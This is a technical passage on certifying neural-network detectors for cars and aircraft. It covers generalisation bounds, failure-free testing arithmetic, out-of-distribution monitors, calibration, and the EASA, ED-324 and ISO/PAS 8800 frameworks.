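Tags can show what a set of test images contains, but an assessor also needs to know how often the detector will fail on untested images. Engineers can estimate this by taking the network's error on its training data and adding a margin for how flexible the network is. Extra layers widen this margin, and for large networks it is usually too wide for the estimate to be useful. Engineers can instead test the finished network on images that played no part in building it. Extra layers don't change how the failure rate is calculated from such a test, but the calculation relies on assumptions that road images easily violate.

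### A margin for flexibility

Training error underestimates error on new examples because training adjusts the weights to fit the training examples. A flexible network can fit these closely without learning anything that applies to new ones. Theorists often measure flexibility by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that a type of classifier can divide into two classes in every possible way. A straight line can divide three points in a plane in all eight ways, provided they don't lie in a row, but it cannot divide any four points in all 16 ways, so its VC dimension is 3.

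Suppose a type of classifier has VC dimension *D* and engineers train it on *N* independent examples, with *N* much larger than *D*. A classical bound by Vladimir Vapnik then holds with 95 per cent confidence:

$$\text{true error} \;\le\; \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{D\left(\ln\frac{2N}{D}+1\right)+\ln 80}{N}}$$

Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) almost completely settled how *D* depends on depth for ReLU networks in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*. With *W* parameters and *L* layers, counting the output layer, the VC dimension grows at most like *W* × *L* × log *W*, and they constructed networks that nearly reach this bound. Parameters near the input add more to the upper bound than parameters near the output. If the units jump between fixed values instead of using ReLU, depth makes no difference.

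The upper bound of Bartlett and colleagues has explicit constants, so it can be calculated for small networks. The last column of the table gives the number of training examples that Vapnik's formula requires, using this bound, for a margin of 10 percentage points.

| Network with 4 inputs and 1 output | Parameters | VC dimension at most | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 61 | 1,070 | 0.9 million |
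| One hidden layer of 102 units | 613 | 15,000 | 13 million |
| Six hidden layers of 10 units | 611 | 37,000 | 31 million |

The last two networks are almost the same size, but the deeper one's bound is about 2.5 times as high because of its depth. These figures are upper limits, and the true VC dimensions may be lower.

The result for the 61-parameter network is usable but weak. If the network replaces a look-up table, engineers can generate as many examples as they like. With 100 million examples, the margin shrinks to 1.2 percentage points, which is still more than a hundred times too large to support a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

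For a network with millions of parameters, the bound guarantees nothing useful at realistic dataset sizes. A classifier with 2.4 million parameters, as many as the smallest YOLO26 model, would need about 2 billion labelled images for a margin of 10 points, even if its VC dimension were no larger than its parameter count. The factor *L* would raise this number further. ImageNet, the collection on which AlexNet won its competition, has about 1.28 million training images.

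### Networks that memorise random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that loose bounds reflect a deeper problem than a lack of effort by theorists. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, with a random one and trained ordinary networks on the result. A photograph of a frog might now be labelled "truck", so the only thing left to learn was which label went with which photograph.

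| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1.21 million | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1.74 million | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Small version of AlexNet | 1.39 million | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Small version of Inception, a deep convolutional network | 1.65 million | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |

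The networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly, using the same training settings and only a little more time. They did no better than guessing on new images. The full-sized Inception network also learned 95.2 per cent of more than a million random ImageNet labels drawn from 1,000 classes.

If a bound on the error on new images depends only on the training error, the design of the network and the number of training images, it has the same value for the small Inception network with true labels as with random ones, because all three are the same. With random labels, the network is wrong on 90 per cent of new images. A valid bound must therefore be at least about 90 per cent, even with true labels, where the measured error is only 14 per cent. A tighter bound must also use something about the trained weights or the data.

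The network with one hidden layer also memorised, so memorising does not require depth. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2*n* + *d* parameters can reproduce any labels for *n* examples with *d* inputs each. For 50,000 photographs with 3,072 colour values each, that is about 103,000 parameters. The networks in the table have at least eleven times as many.

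Engineers often use techniques that discourage memorising, such as penalising large weights. Zhang and colleagues found that these techniques improved test accuracy somewhat, but that networks also did well on new images without them. Researchers are still discussing, for example in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), why a network that could memorise everything learns something useful instead.

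### What tighter bounds depend on

Researchers have since obtained much better bounds. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) start with a second network, the surrogate, whose error is easier to bound. They then count how often the surrogate and the original network give different answers on unlabeled images. The original network's error cannot exceed the surrogate's by more than their rate of disagreement.

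They applied several versions to a deep CIFAR-10 classifier that misclassified 5.84 per cent of the test images. All these bounds hold with 99 per cent confidence.

| Method | Bound on the error |
|---|---|
| Older bound based on the size of the weights | 3.8 × 10²¹ per cent |
| Older bound based on dividing the inputs into regions | 90.6 per cent |
| Surrogate that compresses to about 30 bytes beyond its initial training | 35.1 per cent |
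| Surrogate with slightly random weights (PAC-Bayes) | 28.1 per cent |
| Surrogate trained on a random part of the images | 17.4 per cent |

The best result comes from a surrogate trained on only some of the training images, with the rest used as its test set. The results for the other two surrogates also depend heavily on images left out of their initial training. PAC-Bayes theory bounds the average error of a distribution of networks and adds a penalty for how far training moves that distribution from its starting point. Bazinet and colleagues first trained the network on 60 or 70 per cent of the images, and the distribution hardly moved after that. The compressed surrogate improved little, if at all, after its initial training on half the images.

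An ordinary held-out test does better than any of them. If a classifier is wrong on 5.84 per cent of 10,000 independent test images, its true error is below about 6.4 per cent with the same 99 per cent confidence. A surrogate is more useful when labels are scarce, or when engineers want to compare a network with the compressed copy they will install. For two language models, Bazinet and colleagues could guarantee, without using labels, that the error rate of a version with 4-bit weights would be within about 2 percentage points of the original's.

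Two other recent methods give small margins without holding back test images. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, divide the possible inputs into 200 regions and count the training images in each. They applied this to 30 ImageNet networks with up to 645 million parameters, and their best bound was 30 per cent, for a network with a test error of 20 per cent. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) gives bounds between 8.8 and 10.3 per cent for five small image classifiers. Classical PAC-Bayes bounds for the same networks rise from 148 per cent with 0.1 million parameters to 947 per cent with 4.2 million.

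Each method's bound appears to be the training error plus a fixed margin, whatever the network. The margin is 36.7 percentage points for Than and Phan's bound with randomly placed regions, and 8.7 points for all five bounds in the 2026 paper.

This is hard to reconcile with the random-label experiment. Inception got 4.8 per cent of its random ImageNet training labels wrong, so Than and Phan's method would put its error on new images at no more than about 41 per cent. The real figure is 99.9 per cent, because the labels are random across 1,000 classes. Their theorem probably needs an unstated condition, and the same doubt applies to the other method. An assessor should ask whether a network that had memorised random labels would also have received the certificate before accepting any certificate calculated from training data.

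Regulators are nevertheless interested in such bounds. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made generalisation guarantees one of three technical themes in a research project on approving machine learning.

### Thirty thousand trials without a failure

The held-out test needs no theory of networks. If a detector fails on a fraction *p* of independent trials, the probability that it passes *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Engineers who see no failures can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, every *p* for which this probability is below 0.05. That leaves

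$$p \;\le\; 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \;\approx\; \frac{3}{n}$$

Testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure to support a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000, and more if any failures occur.

| Failures in the test | Trials needed to support 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 105,000 |
| 10 | 170,000 |

The calculation does not depend on the number of layers or parameters, so the 61-parameter network and the largest YOLO26 model need the same number of trials. Niemi (2025) makes the same point about several textbook inequalities for sampled data in the bachelor's thesis *Guarantees in deep neural networks predictions*, and adds that the number of samples they require often limits their use. Hoeffding's inequality, for example, requires about 184 million trials to show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is within 1 in 10,000 of the measured one.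 The exact formula is much better for rare failures.

The test images must also have had no influence on the network. Suppose engineers train 20 versions, test each on the same 30,000 images and keep one that passes. Testing 20 versions makes it more likely that one with a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 will pass by chance. To keep the overall confidence at 95 per cent, a standard correction requires each test to reach 99.75 per cent, which takes about 60,000 trials without a failure. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) warn in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, that developers may invalidate the guarantee if they do not carefully control any evaluation of several models on the test set.

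### What the failure rate is a rate of

Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, connect the test to an established safety measure, the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508. Let *O*(*x*) be the probability that the system in use will meet the input *x*. If *f*(*x*) is the right answer and *f̂*(*x*) the network's, the probability of failure is the sum of *O*(*x*) over all inputs for which the network is wrong:

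$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x:\ \hat f(x) \neq f(x)} O(x)$$

Zhao and colleagues split a network's error rate into three parts. Some errors are unavoidable because people disagree about the right label. Even the best network of the chosen design would make some others, and the rest occur because training did not find that best network. They place the number of layers under the second part. A test measures only the total, so an engineer can't tell from it whether to add layers, train for longer or correct the labelling instructions.

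The formula also shows that the failure rate belongs to the network and its surroundings together. As an invented example, suppose that 1 per cent of a car's encounters with pedestrians take place on rainy nights, and that the detector misses 1 in 100 pedestrians then and 1 in a million otherwise. The overall rate is

$$0.01 \times 0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.000001 \approx 0.0001$$

or about 1 in 10,000. About 99 per cent of the misses come from 1 per cent of the encounters. If the manufacturer then sells the car in a place where 10 per cent of encounters happen on rainy nights, the rate rises to about 1 in 1,000, although nobody has changed the network. Zhao and colleagues call such changes in the conditions of use a major challenge for every safety argument based on field testing.

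A random sample of 30,000 encounters would include only about 300 on rainy nights. Even if the detector found all 300 pedestrians, that would support a failure rate of no better than 1 in 100 for those nights. To support a rate of 1 in 10,000, the engineers need 30,000 rainy-night encounters. They could collect about 3 million encounters at random, or deliberately collect data on rainy nights. Deliberate collection requires far fewer encounters, but the engineers must then estimate how often each condition occurs in use and weight the results accordingly.

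Rarer conditions may be missing altogether. A condition that occurs in 1 encounter out of 30,000, such as a pedestrian crawling out of a ditch, has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in 30,000 random encounters. The calculation still gives a correct upper bound on the overall rate, but it gives no assurance about any particular danger.

### Video images are not separate trials

A camera that records 20 images per second produces 30,000 images in 25 minutes. If each pedestrian stays in view for 5 seconds, those images show about 300 people, 100 times each. A detector that finds a person in the first image will probably find them in the next, and an unusual coat may cause it to miss someone in all 100.

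In the extreme case where the detector finds each person either in all of their images or in none, the 25 minutes of video amount to 300 trials, not 30,000. If there are no failures, 300 trials support a failure rate of at most 1 in 100. Testing 30,000 different people would take about 42 hours of video with someone always in view, or 3 million images. Even then, 500 people filmed on one street on one afternoon share the same light, background and camera, so they provide less evidence than 500 people filmed in different places.

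Zhao and colleagues cite research on dependence between successive demands and report a belief that this dependence has a negligible effect when failures are rare or absent, though they ask for further study. That can't be true of neighbouring video images, where counting images rather than pedestrians changes the result a hundredfold. A test report should therefore state how many people, places and days it covers as well as how many images.

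Large failure-free samples are hard to obtain, so Zhao and colleagues propose combining failure-free tests with confidence gained earlier from how the engineers built and analysed the network. The assessor might begin with 90 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. Ordinary Bayesian statistics would also require a probability for every other possible rate. Their conservative version needs only the 90 per cent claim and assumes the worst about everything else. This avoids a common source of over-optimism, but somebody still has to justify the 90 per cent, and coverage figures and proofs about tiny regions around single images provide little basis for it.

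### Why pixel density fails to flag unfamiliar images

A test result covers only the conditions sampled, so the vehicle needs a way to detect when it has left them. According to Cima and colleagues, performance can be guaranteed only if the inputs fit the distribution identified during development. Bishop's method checked this for small networks by rejecting inputs where the training data were sparse. Later generative models, themselves deep networks, could calculate a density for whole images.

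In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained deep generative models on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles. The models assigned a higher density to photographs of house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 photographs, so a monitor that rejects low-density inputs would accept the house numbers. The problem did not arise when a model was trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10.

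A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose each colour value in an image independently follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The density is highest when every value is exactly average, which gives a blank image. With 3,072 values per image, the blank image has a density about 10⁶⁶⁷ times that of a typical one. Blank images still almost never occur, because vastly more images differ somewhat from the average than match it in every value. Halving a typical image's contrast multiplies its density by about 10⁵⁰⁰.

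Images of house numbers have a similar average to the CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less around it, and Nalisnick and colleagues attributed much of the effect to this. With two inputs, such as an engine's speed and load, the same calculation gives a density at the peak only about 2.7 times that at a typical point, so Bishop's threshold works well. The problem comes from the number of inputs, not from the depth of the network that the monitor protects.

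An engineer could also reject images whose density is too high. This catches the blank image, but an unfamiliar image with the usual amount of contrast and detail may still have an ordinary density.

### Monitors that use the network's own features

Many current monitors look at the values in a late layer of the network instead of at the pixels. A typical image classifier reduces hundreds of thousands of colour values to a few hundred or a few thousand features before it gives its answer. In 2018 Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed a method that works as follows:

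1. The engineers run the training images through the network and record the feature values *z* in a chosen layer.
2. For each class *c*, they calculate the average μ of these values. They also calculate a matrix Σ that describes how the features vary together within the classes.
3. In operation, the monitor calculates the distance from the new image's features to the nearest class average:

$$d(z)^2 = \min_c\; (z-\mu_c)^{\mathsf T}\, \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c)$$

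4. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises a warning.

This is close to Bishop's method with one bell curve per class, applied to features instead of raw inputs. Other monitors compare a new input's features with those of the nearest training examples, or use the scores from the last layer. The monitor that Cheng and colleagues attached to Audi's network is of the same kind. It checks whether values in a late layer stay within recorded ranges.

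Depth probably helps a network detect unfamiliar images, because a late layer can respond to wheels or faces, while the units of a single hidden layer work directly on pixels. But training keeps the information that separates the known classes and may discard everything else. A network that has learned to tell pedestrians from cars by their outlines may compute the same features for a statue as for a person, and then no calculation on those features can separate the two.

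The threshold is again a compromise between false alarms and missed unfamiliar images. Researchers often set it so that the monitor accepts 95 per cent of familiar images, and report the share of unfamiliar images it wrongly accepts. At 20 images per second, rejecting 5 per cent of familiar images means one false alarm per second on average. A vehicle cannot stop each time, so engineers must combine warnings over several images or accept a looser threshold that misses more unfamiliar images.

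The 3/*n* rule also has no equivalent for a monitor, because it requires a random sample of the situations the system will meet, and nobody can sample at random from everything the engineers failed to foresee. A monitor that catches 99 per cent of house-number images may still miss most images of overturned lorries.

### Unfamiliar objects and detectors in 2025

This is harder with object detectors because a single image can contain both familiar and unfamiliar objects. YOLO detectors often report an unfamiliar object as a known one, so engineers add a monitor that checks each detection. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models* (2025), Weicheng He and colleagues examined the images used to test such monitors. These images were supposed to contain no objects of the known classes, but about 13 per cent of the objects the detector found in them belonged to those classes.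 The tests therefore penalised monitors for correctly accepting those objects.

He and colleagues also created images of objects that resemble the known classes without belonging to them, and trained the detectors further to ignore such objects. This training and a monitor together reduced false detections of unfamiliar objects by 88 per cent on a collection of driving scenes. That is a large improvement for a system that brakes too often, but a detector that has learned to ignore a strange object gives no warning when one is lying in the road.

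*FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) addresses this second danger. It sorted unfamiliar objects by how much they resemble the known classes and measured how often detectors missed or mislabelled them. Detectors located similar objects more easily but also mislabelled them as known ones more often. They had more trouble locating very different objects, and a monitor that checks boxes cannot act on an object the detector has not boxed.

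### Calibration and depth

Even on familiar images, a planner that decides whether to brake needs to know how far to trust each box. A detector is calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right, so that about 80 per cent of the boxes with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. To measure this, engineers sort the predictions into groups of similar confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

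$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{average confidence}_b\big|$$

Here *n*_b is the number of predictions in group *b* and *n* is the total. Suppose a detector gives 600 boxes a confidence of 0.9, of which 480 are correct, and 400 boxes a confidence of 0.6, of which 240 are correct. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.1 in the first group and equals it in the second, so the error is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06.

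In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Chuan Guo and colleagues found that the networks of the time were much more overconfident than older ones. They compared a five-layer network with a 1998 design to a 110-layer network, both classifying small photographs into 100 classes. The newer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was far higher than its accuracy, while the older network's was close.

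Guo and colleagues then varied depth while keeping 64 filters (sets of convolution weights) in each layer, and the calibration error grew with the number of layers. Because each extra layer also adds parameters, this result alone cannot show that depth is the cause. The error also grew when they kept the depth at 14 layers and increased the number of filters, so the experiments link overconfidence to capacity in general. Their explanation is that once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce the training error further only by becoming more confident, and this confidence does not carry over to new images.

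They recommended a simple remedy called temperature scaling, which divides all the scores in the last layer by one number *T* before the network converts them into confidences. With two classes and scores of 4 and 1, for example, setting *T* = 2 lowers the network's confidence in the first class from 0.95 to 0.82. The order of the classes never changes, so accuracy stays the same. Engineers choose *T* using images that were not used for training. For the 110-layer network, temperature scaling cut the calibration error from about 16.5 per cent to about 1.3 per cent.

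Four years later, Matthias Minderer and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer networks in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), which covered 180 image classifiers from 16 families. The most recent designs, especially those without convolution, were among the most accurate and best calibrated. Neither size nor the amount of earlier training fully explained the differences, which suggests that the type of design matters a great deal. An assessor therefore has to measure whether a network's confidence is trustworthy, rather than infer it from the number of layers.

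That measurement has the same limits as any other held-out test. Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues found in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) that calibration generally worsened as test images differed more from the training images, and that a temperature chosen on familiar images did not prevent this. The confidence scores therefore tend to be less reliable in fog or snow, when the vehicle most depends on them.

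Selim Kuzucu and colleagues reported in *On Calibration of Object Detectors* (2024) that corrections applied after training, which need little computation, calibrated object detectors better than special training methods did when both were evaluated properly. These corrections adjust confidence scores only for the boxes a detector outputs. A pedestrian it misses completely has no box to score, so even a perfectly calibrated detector can overlook someone directly in front of the car.

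## Aviation and road rules for trained networks, 2020 to 2026

Test results and monitors help a developer get approval only if an authority has agreed to accept them as evidence. Since about 2020, aviation authorities and manufacturers have been working out what to accept, and the car industry got its own document in 2024.

According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), existing aviation standards assume that engineers work from knowledge such as requirements and models, that people design software so that others can understand and audit it, and that source code traces to requirements. None of these assumptions holds for the weights of a trained network. EASA concluded in 2021 that assurance should therefore move to the data and the learning process (Aviation Today, 2021). It called this approach learning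 assurance and saw the main challenge as guaranteeing that a network performs well enough on data it was not trained on.

### The W-shaped process

EASA developed this approach with Daedalean. EASA called their first joint report, published in March 2020, a first major step in defining learning assurance. The report's main product was a development process shaped like a W instead of the usual V. Engineers work down from requirements through data to a trained model, up to verify it, down again to install it on the aircraft's computer, and up through a second round of verification.

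The stages in the table come from the second report, by Cima and colleagues. The middle column matches each stage to its nearest counterpart in conventional software development, and these matches are a matter of interpretation.

| Stage | Nearest conventional counterpart | What the engineers produce |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | Low-level requirements | Labelled data sets for training, validation and testing that meet written data requirements |
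| Learning process management | Design and coding standards | The chosen metrics, candidate network designs and rule for selecting a model |
| Model training | Writing source code | One selected model |
| Learning process verification | Tests based on requirements | Results on the test set, with an analysis of failures |
| Model implementation | Compiling | A version of the model for the aircraft's hardware |
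| Inference model verification and integration | Tests on the target computer | Running time, memory use and accuracy of the installed version |
| Independent data and learning verification | Checking traceability | Confirmation that the data met the requirements and that the engineers used them correctly |

Ordinary system engineering covers the two ends of the W, where engineers assign requirements to the network and later verify them.

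Suppose a camera system has to find the runway during an approach. The engineers first state its operational design domain, the conditions it is meant to work in. These might be daylight, visibility of at least 5 kilometres, paved runways and distances from 500 metres to 5 kilometres. They turn these conditions into data requirements, which cover what images they need, how many of each kind and how to label them.

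The data must be complete, covering the whole domain, and representative, with conditions appearing about as often as in real use. These aims can conflict, because adding images to cover a rare condition such as haze makes the data less representative, and engineers must then weight the results.

Before training starts, the engineers choose the metrics and the candidate networks, including how many layers to try. Deciding this early keeps them from picking whichever metric favours the finished network. The assessors of the sleep monitor Questar criticised its developers for setting performance targets only at the end.

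During training, engineers compare versions of the network on the validation data and select one. Engineers use the test set only in the next stage. Cima and colleagues corrected the first report's wording, which could have suggested that the test set plays a part in the selection. The failures found with the test set go to the engineers responsible for the safety of the whole aircraft. If the network mostly misses wet runways, for example, they can exclude wet runways from the permitted conditions or add another sensor.

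Much of this resembles the Aston guidelines of 1997, which already treated data as part of the program and called for documented training. The W-shaped process goes further by deriving the data from stated operating conditions and verifying the network twice.

Structural coverage, a conventional objective, can expose code that no requirement calls for, but no method fully replaces it for finding unwanted behaviour in a set of weights. In its 2024 guidance, EASA lists showing the absence of unintended behaviour among the main challenges. Engineers can look for such behaviour with robustness tests and failure analysis, but they cannot account for every weight.

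### Why engineers verify the network twice

Developers usually train a network on powerful computers that would not fit in an aircraft. To install it, they may round its weights to fewer digits, remove connections that contribute little, or merge several calculations into one. Each of these steps can change the network's outputs, so results for the trained model do not automatically apply to the installed one.

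Depth matters here, at least for a calculation that assumes the worst. Suppose rounding adds an error of at most δ in each layer, and each layer magnifies the error it receives by a factor of at most *L*. After *k* layers, the total error is at most

$$\delta\,(1 + L + L^2 + \cdots + L^{k-1})$$

With *L* = 1.5, the bound is δ for one layer, about 113δ for ten and more than a billion δ for fifty. The true error is usually much smaller, for the same reasons that the product of the layers' constants overstates a network's sensitivity. The bound is therefore of little use for a deep network, even if rounding does no harm.

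Engineers can avoid the calculation by running the trained and installed models on the same images. If the two agree on all of 30,000 independent images, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the models disagree on at most about 1 image in 10,000. If they are also 95 per cent confident that the trained model fails on at most 1 in 10,000, they can be at least 90 per cent confident that the installed model fails on at most 2 in 10,000. The comparison needs no labels, but for an object detector, engineers must define when two slightly different sets of boxes count as agreement.

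The second round of verification also covers ordinary software properties such as memory use. A network usually performs the same multiplications for every image, so its running time is easier to predict than that of a program with many branches. But the hardware can make it less predictable. Cima and colleagues note that neural networks require complex hardware, and their report has an appendix on graphics processors.

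### From concept papers to a proposed rule

EASA published its first guidance on machine learning in December 2021, for systems that assist people. Issue 02 of its concept paper followed in March 2024 and added systems that share tasks with people. The paper covers machine learning in general, including deep learning. EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives, not as definitive guidance. Until rules exist, EASA can apply the objectives to a single certification project through a document called a certification review item.

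EASA (2026) distinguishes four levels of AI by the role of the human user. The examples in the last column are invented and all use the same network, which finds other aircraft in camera images.

| Level | Role of the system | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Processes information without direct interaction with the user or a link to decisions | Sorts stored flight videos |
| 1 | Assists a person | Marks nearby aircraft on the pilot's display |
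| 2 | Decides or acts under human oversight | Starts an avoiding turn while the pilot supervises |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention | Avoids traffic on a drone that nobody is watching |

EASA managed a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find practical ways of meeting objectives that specify no method, such as "show that the data are representative". According to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence*, Airbus Protect, the French national measurement laboratory LNE and the company Numalis carried out the project with European research funding. They studied generalisation, the completeness and representativeness of data, and the robustness of models. In Issue 02, EASA expects to use this project, certification experience and new industry standards to fill in its methods of compliance.

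The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements for high-risk systems in areas such as risk management, data and human oversight. For aircraft, these requirements apply through aviation law, not directly. EASA published its first proposal for such rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal contains general specifications on AI assurance, human factors and ethics for Level 1 and 2 systems.

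A second proposal is meant to adapt this framework to individual fields such as aircraft design, flight operations and air traffic control. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the work, lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks that may need to change. EASA planned to publish the second proposal in 2026, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*.

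Neither proposal has become a rule. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments on the first closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses by 10 September. The second proposal was still to come. A manufacturer applying for approval now therefore has to agree with EASA on much of the evidence case by case.

On 3 June 2026, EASA released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, open for comment until 12 August. EASA (2026) says it adds Level 3 systems, symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules and facts) and reinforcement learning (in which a system learns from the results of its own actions). This is also a proposal, and Issue 02 remains the basis for the current rulemaking.

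### A joint standard that stops at level C

EASA's papers set objectives, but industry standards usually supply the detailed way to meet them, as DO-178C does for ordinary software. EUROCAE, a European organisation that writes standards for aviation equipment, and SAE International are writing the equivalent for trained networks as a joint document, numbered ED-324 by EUROCAE and ARP6983 by SAE. A committee with members from industry, authorities and universities has worked on it since 2019. The secretary of EUROCAE's working group is Radoslaw Zakrzewski, who developed the grid tests for small networks in the early 2000s.

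The August 2025 draft introduces the "machine learning constituent", one or more trained models and the data processing they need to run. Conventional standards still cover everything around it, so the committee does not have to rewrite the rules for whole aircraft. However, someone must still write requirements for the constituent that are precise enough to test.

SAE International and EUROCAE limit the first issue to supervised learning (training on labelled examples) and to networks that stop learning before installation. This meets Kurd and Kelly's criterion of repeatable behaviour. For airborne systems, the draft also excludes networks that the safety analysis assigns a level above C, which are those whose failure could directly be hazardous or catastrophic.

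The committee justifies this limit by the uncertainties of a new technology, and the arithmetic of testing also supports it. For large aeroplanes, engineers usually accept a "major" failure condition, the kind associated with level C, at most once in 100,000 flight hours. By the 3/*n* rule, 300,000 hours without such a failure would support that rate, if the hours are independent and representative. A hundred aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would fly that many hours in one year. The same fleet would need 100 years for a hazardous condition, at one in 10 million hours, and 10,000 years for a catastrophic one.

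The limit also means that the committee does not have to decide what should replace MC/DC, the coverage criterion that DO-178C requires at level A. Research on coverage inside networks has not produced a convincing replacement. At level C, DO-178C requires only statement coverage, which a few inputs achieve for the code that runs a network.

A network at level C might still contribute to a more critical function. ARP4754A, the aerospace standard for system development, can permit a lower level for one part if another part is sufficiently independent and meets the higher level. Developers then have to show that the two parts do not fail together, as they might if both relied on the same camera.

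Finishing the document has taken longer than planned. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* now gives 31 December 2026 as the target and still lists ED-324 as a draft. A document with supporting information and another with examples of use are due in June 2027. A second issue of the standard is meant to cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning.

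In the United States, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) also recommends new standards and certification processes for AI. It appeared in June 2026, but the project behind it ended in September 2024, before EASA's proposal and the latest drafts of ED-324. It is therefore better read as evidence of what was missing in 2024 than as a judgement on those newer documents.

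The American study also assessed run-time assurance, in which a simpler, trusted program monitors the network and takes over if the network leaves safe limits. Suppose a network gives a dangerous steering command once in 1,000 flight hours, and the trusted program misses 1 in 1,000 of these commands. Dangerous commands then take effect about once in a million flight hours. The trusted program must detect danger from something it can measure, such as height or distance to terrain. Run-time assurance therefore suits a network that steers an aircraft better than it suits an object detector, because checking the detector's output cannot reveal an aircraft that the detector missed.

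### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for cars

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a car. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that occur when every part works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation. For example, a detector can miss a pedestrian in low sun without any fault in the camera, computer or software. Engineers following ISO 21448 aim to reduce both known and undiscovered hazardous situations.

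Neither standard explains in detail how to develop and check a trained network, so ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. ISO can issue a publicly available specification (PAS) faster than a full standard but must review it after a few years. ISO/PAS 8800 covers three sources of unsafe behaviour in AI components. The network may produce an inadequate output, for example when the sun is low. Developers may make a systematic error, such as using a labelling program that shifts every bounding box. Hardware may fail at random, for example when a memory fault changes a weight.

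The specification guides developers from the vehicle's safety requirements to requirements for the AI component, and then to its data, tests and monitoring in use. For example, a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 7 metres if detection takes half a second, and another 14 metres while braking at 7 metres per second squared. To stop in time, it must therefore detect a pedestrian at least 21 metres ahead. Engineers might add a margin and require detection from 30 metres within half a second. They can then specify images of people at these distances in each kind of lighting, and count a test as failed if the detector finds the person too late.

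A requirement of this kind also addresses Willers and colleagues' complaint that the usual metrics treat near and distant pedestrians alike, but it still does not define what a pedestrian looks like.

Salay and colleagues had found that many of the programming techniques in ISO 26262 do not apply to trained components. ISO/PAS 8800 gives developers a framework for choosing other evidence and explaining why it is enough. It calls for an assurance argument for the AI component, which becomes part of the vehicle's safety case. The specification sets no general maximum for a detector's miss rate, so the quality of the argument depends on the people who write and review it.

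### Whether layers or parameters decide the demands

None of these documents uses the number of layers or parameters to set the amount of evidence required. EASA wants the effort to match the safety risk and how far people rely on the system. In the ED-324 draft, the effect of a failure on the aircraft determines the objectives. For cars, the hazard ratings in ISO 26262 set the level. The rating for how well people can avoid the harm partly reflects the degree of automation, since a driver who is not watching the road can do little to avoid it. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the requirements in NPA 2025-07 as independent of technology.

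Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* defines deep learning as the part of machine learning in which multilayered networks learn from large amounts of data. The definition sorts techniques but does not create a class with stricter requirements.

The argument for judging systems by function and criticality is that harm depends on what a system does. A 61-parameter network that controls an engine's fuel can cause a crash, which a 50-million-parameter detector that sorts stored videos cannot do directly. The degree of automation matters because a person may catch an error before it does damage. EASA warns, however, that having a human "in the loop" is not enough, since people may trust a system too much or too little. It applies the same reasoning to AI tools used in engineering work, which may need no qualification if someone fully and independently checks their output.

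The case for basing rules on the number of layers or parameters is that larger networks are harder to explain, and proofs about them often take longer. Issue 02 lists model complexity as one reason people struggle to understand a network's behaviour. A regulator could therefore require more tests above a certain size, or ban deep networks from the most critical functions.

Such a threshold would be hard to apply sensibly. The layer count of a YOLO26 model depends on whether one counts individual operations, blocks or the longest path. Developers could also avoid the limit by making each layer wider, without making the network easier to test. And a ban could push them towards worse networks. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a network with a single hidden layer did far worse on new photographs than deep convolutional networks, though largely because it lacked convolution.

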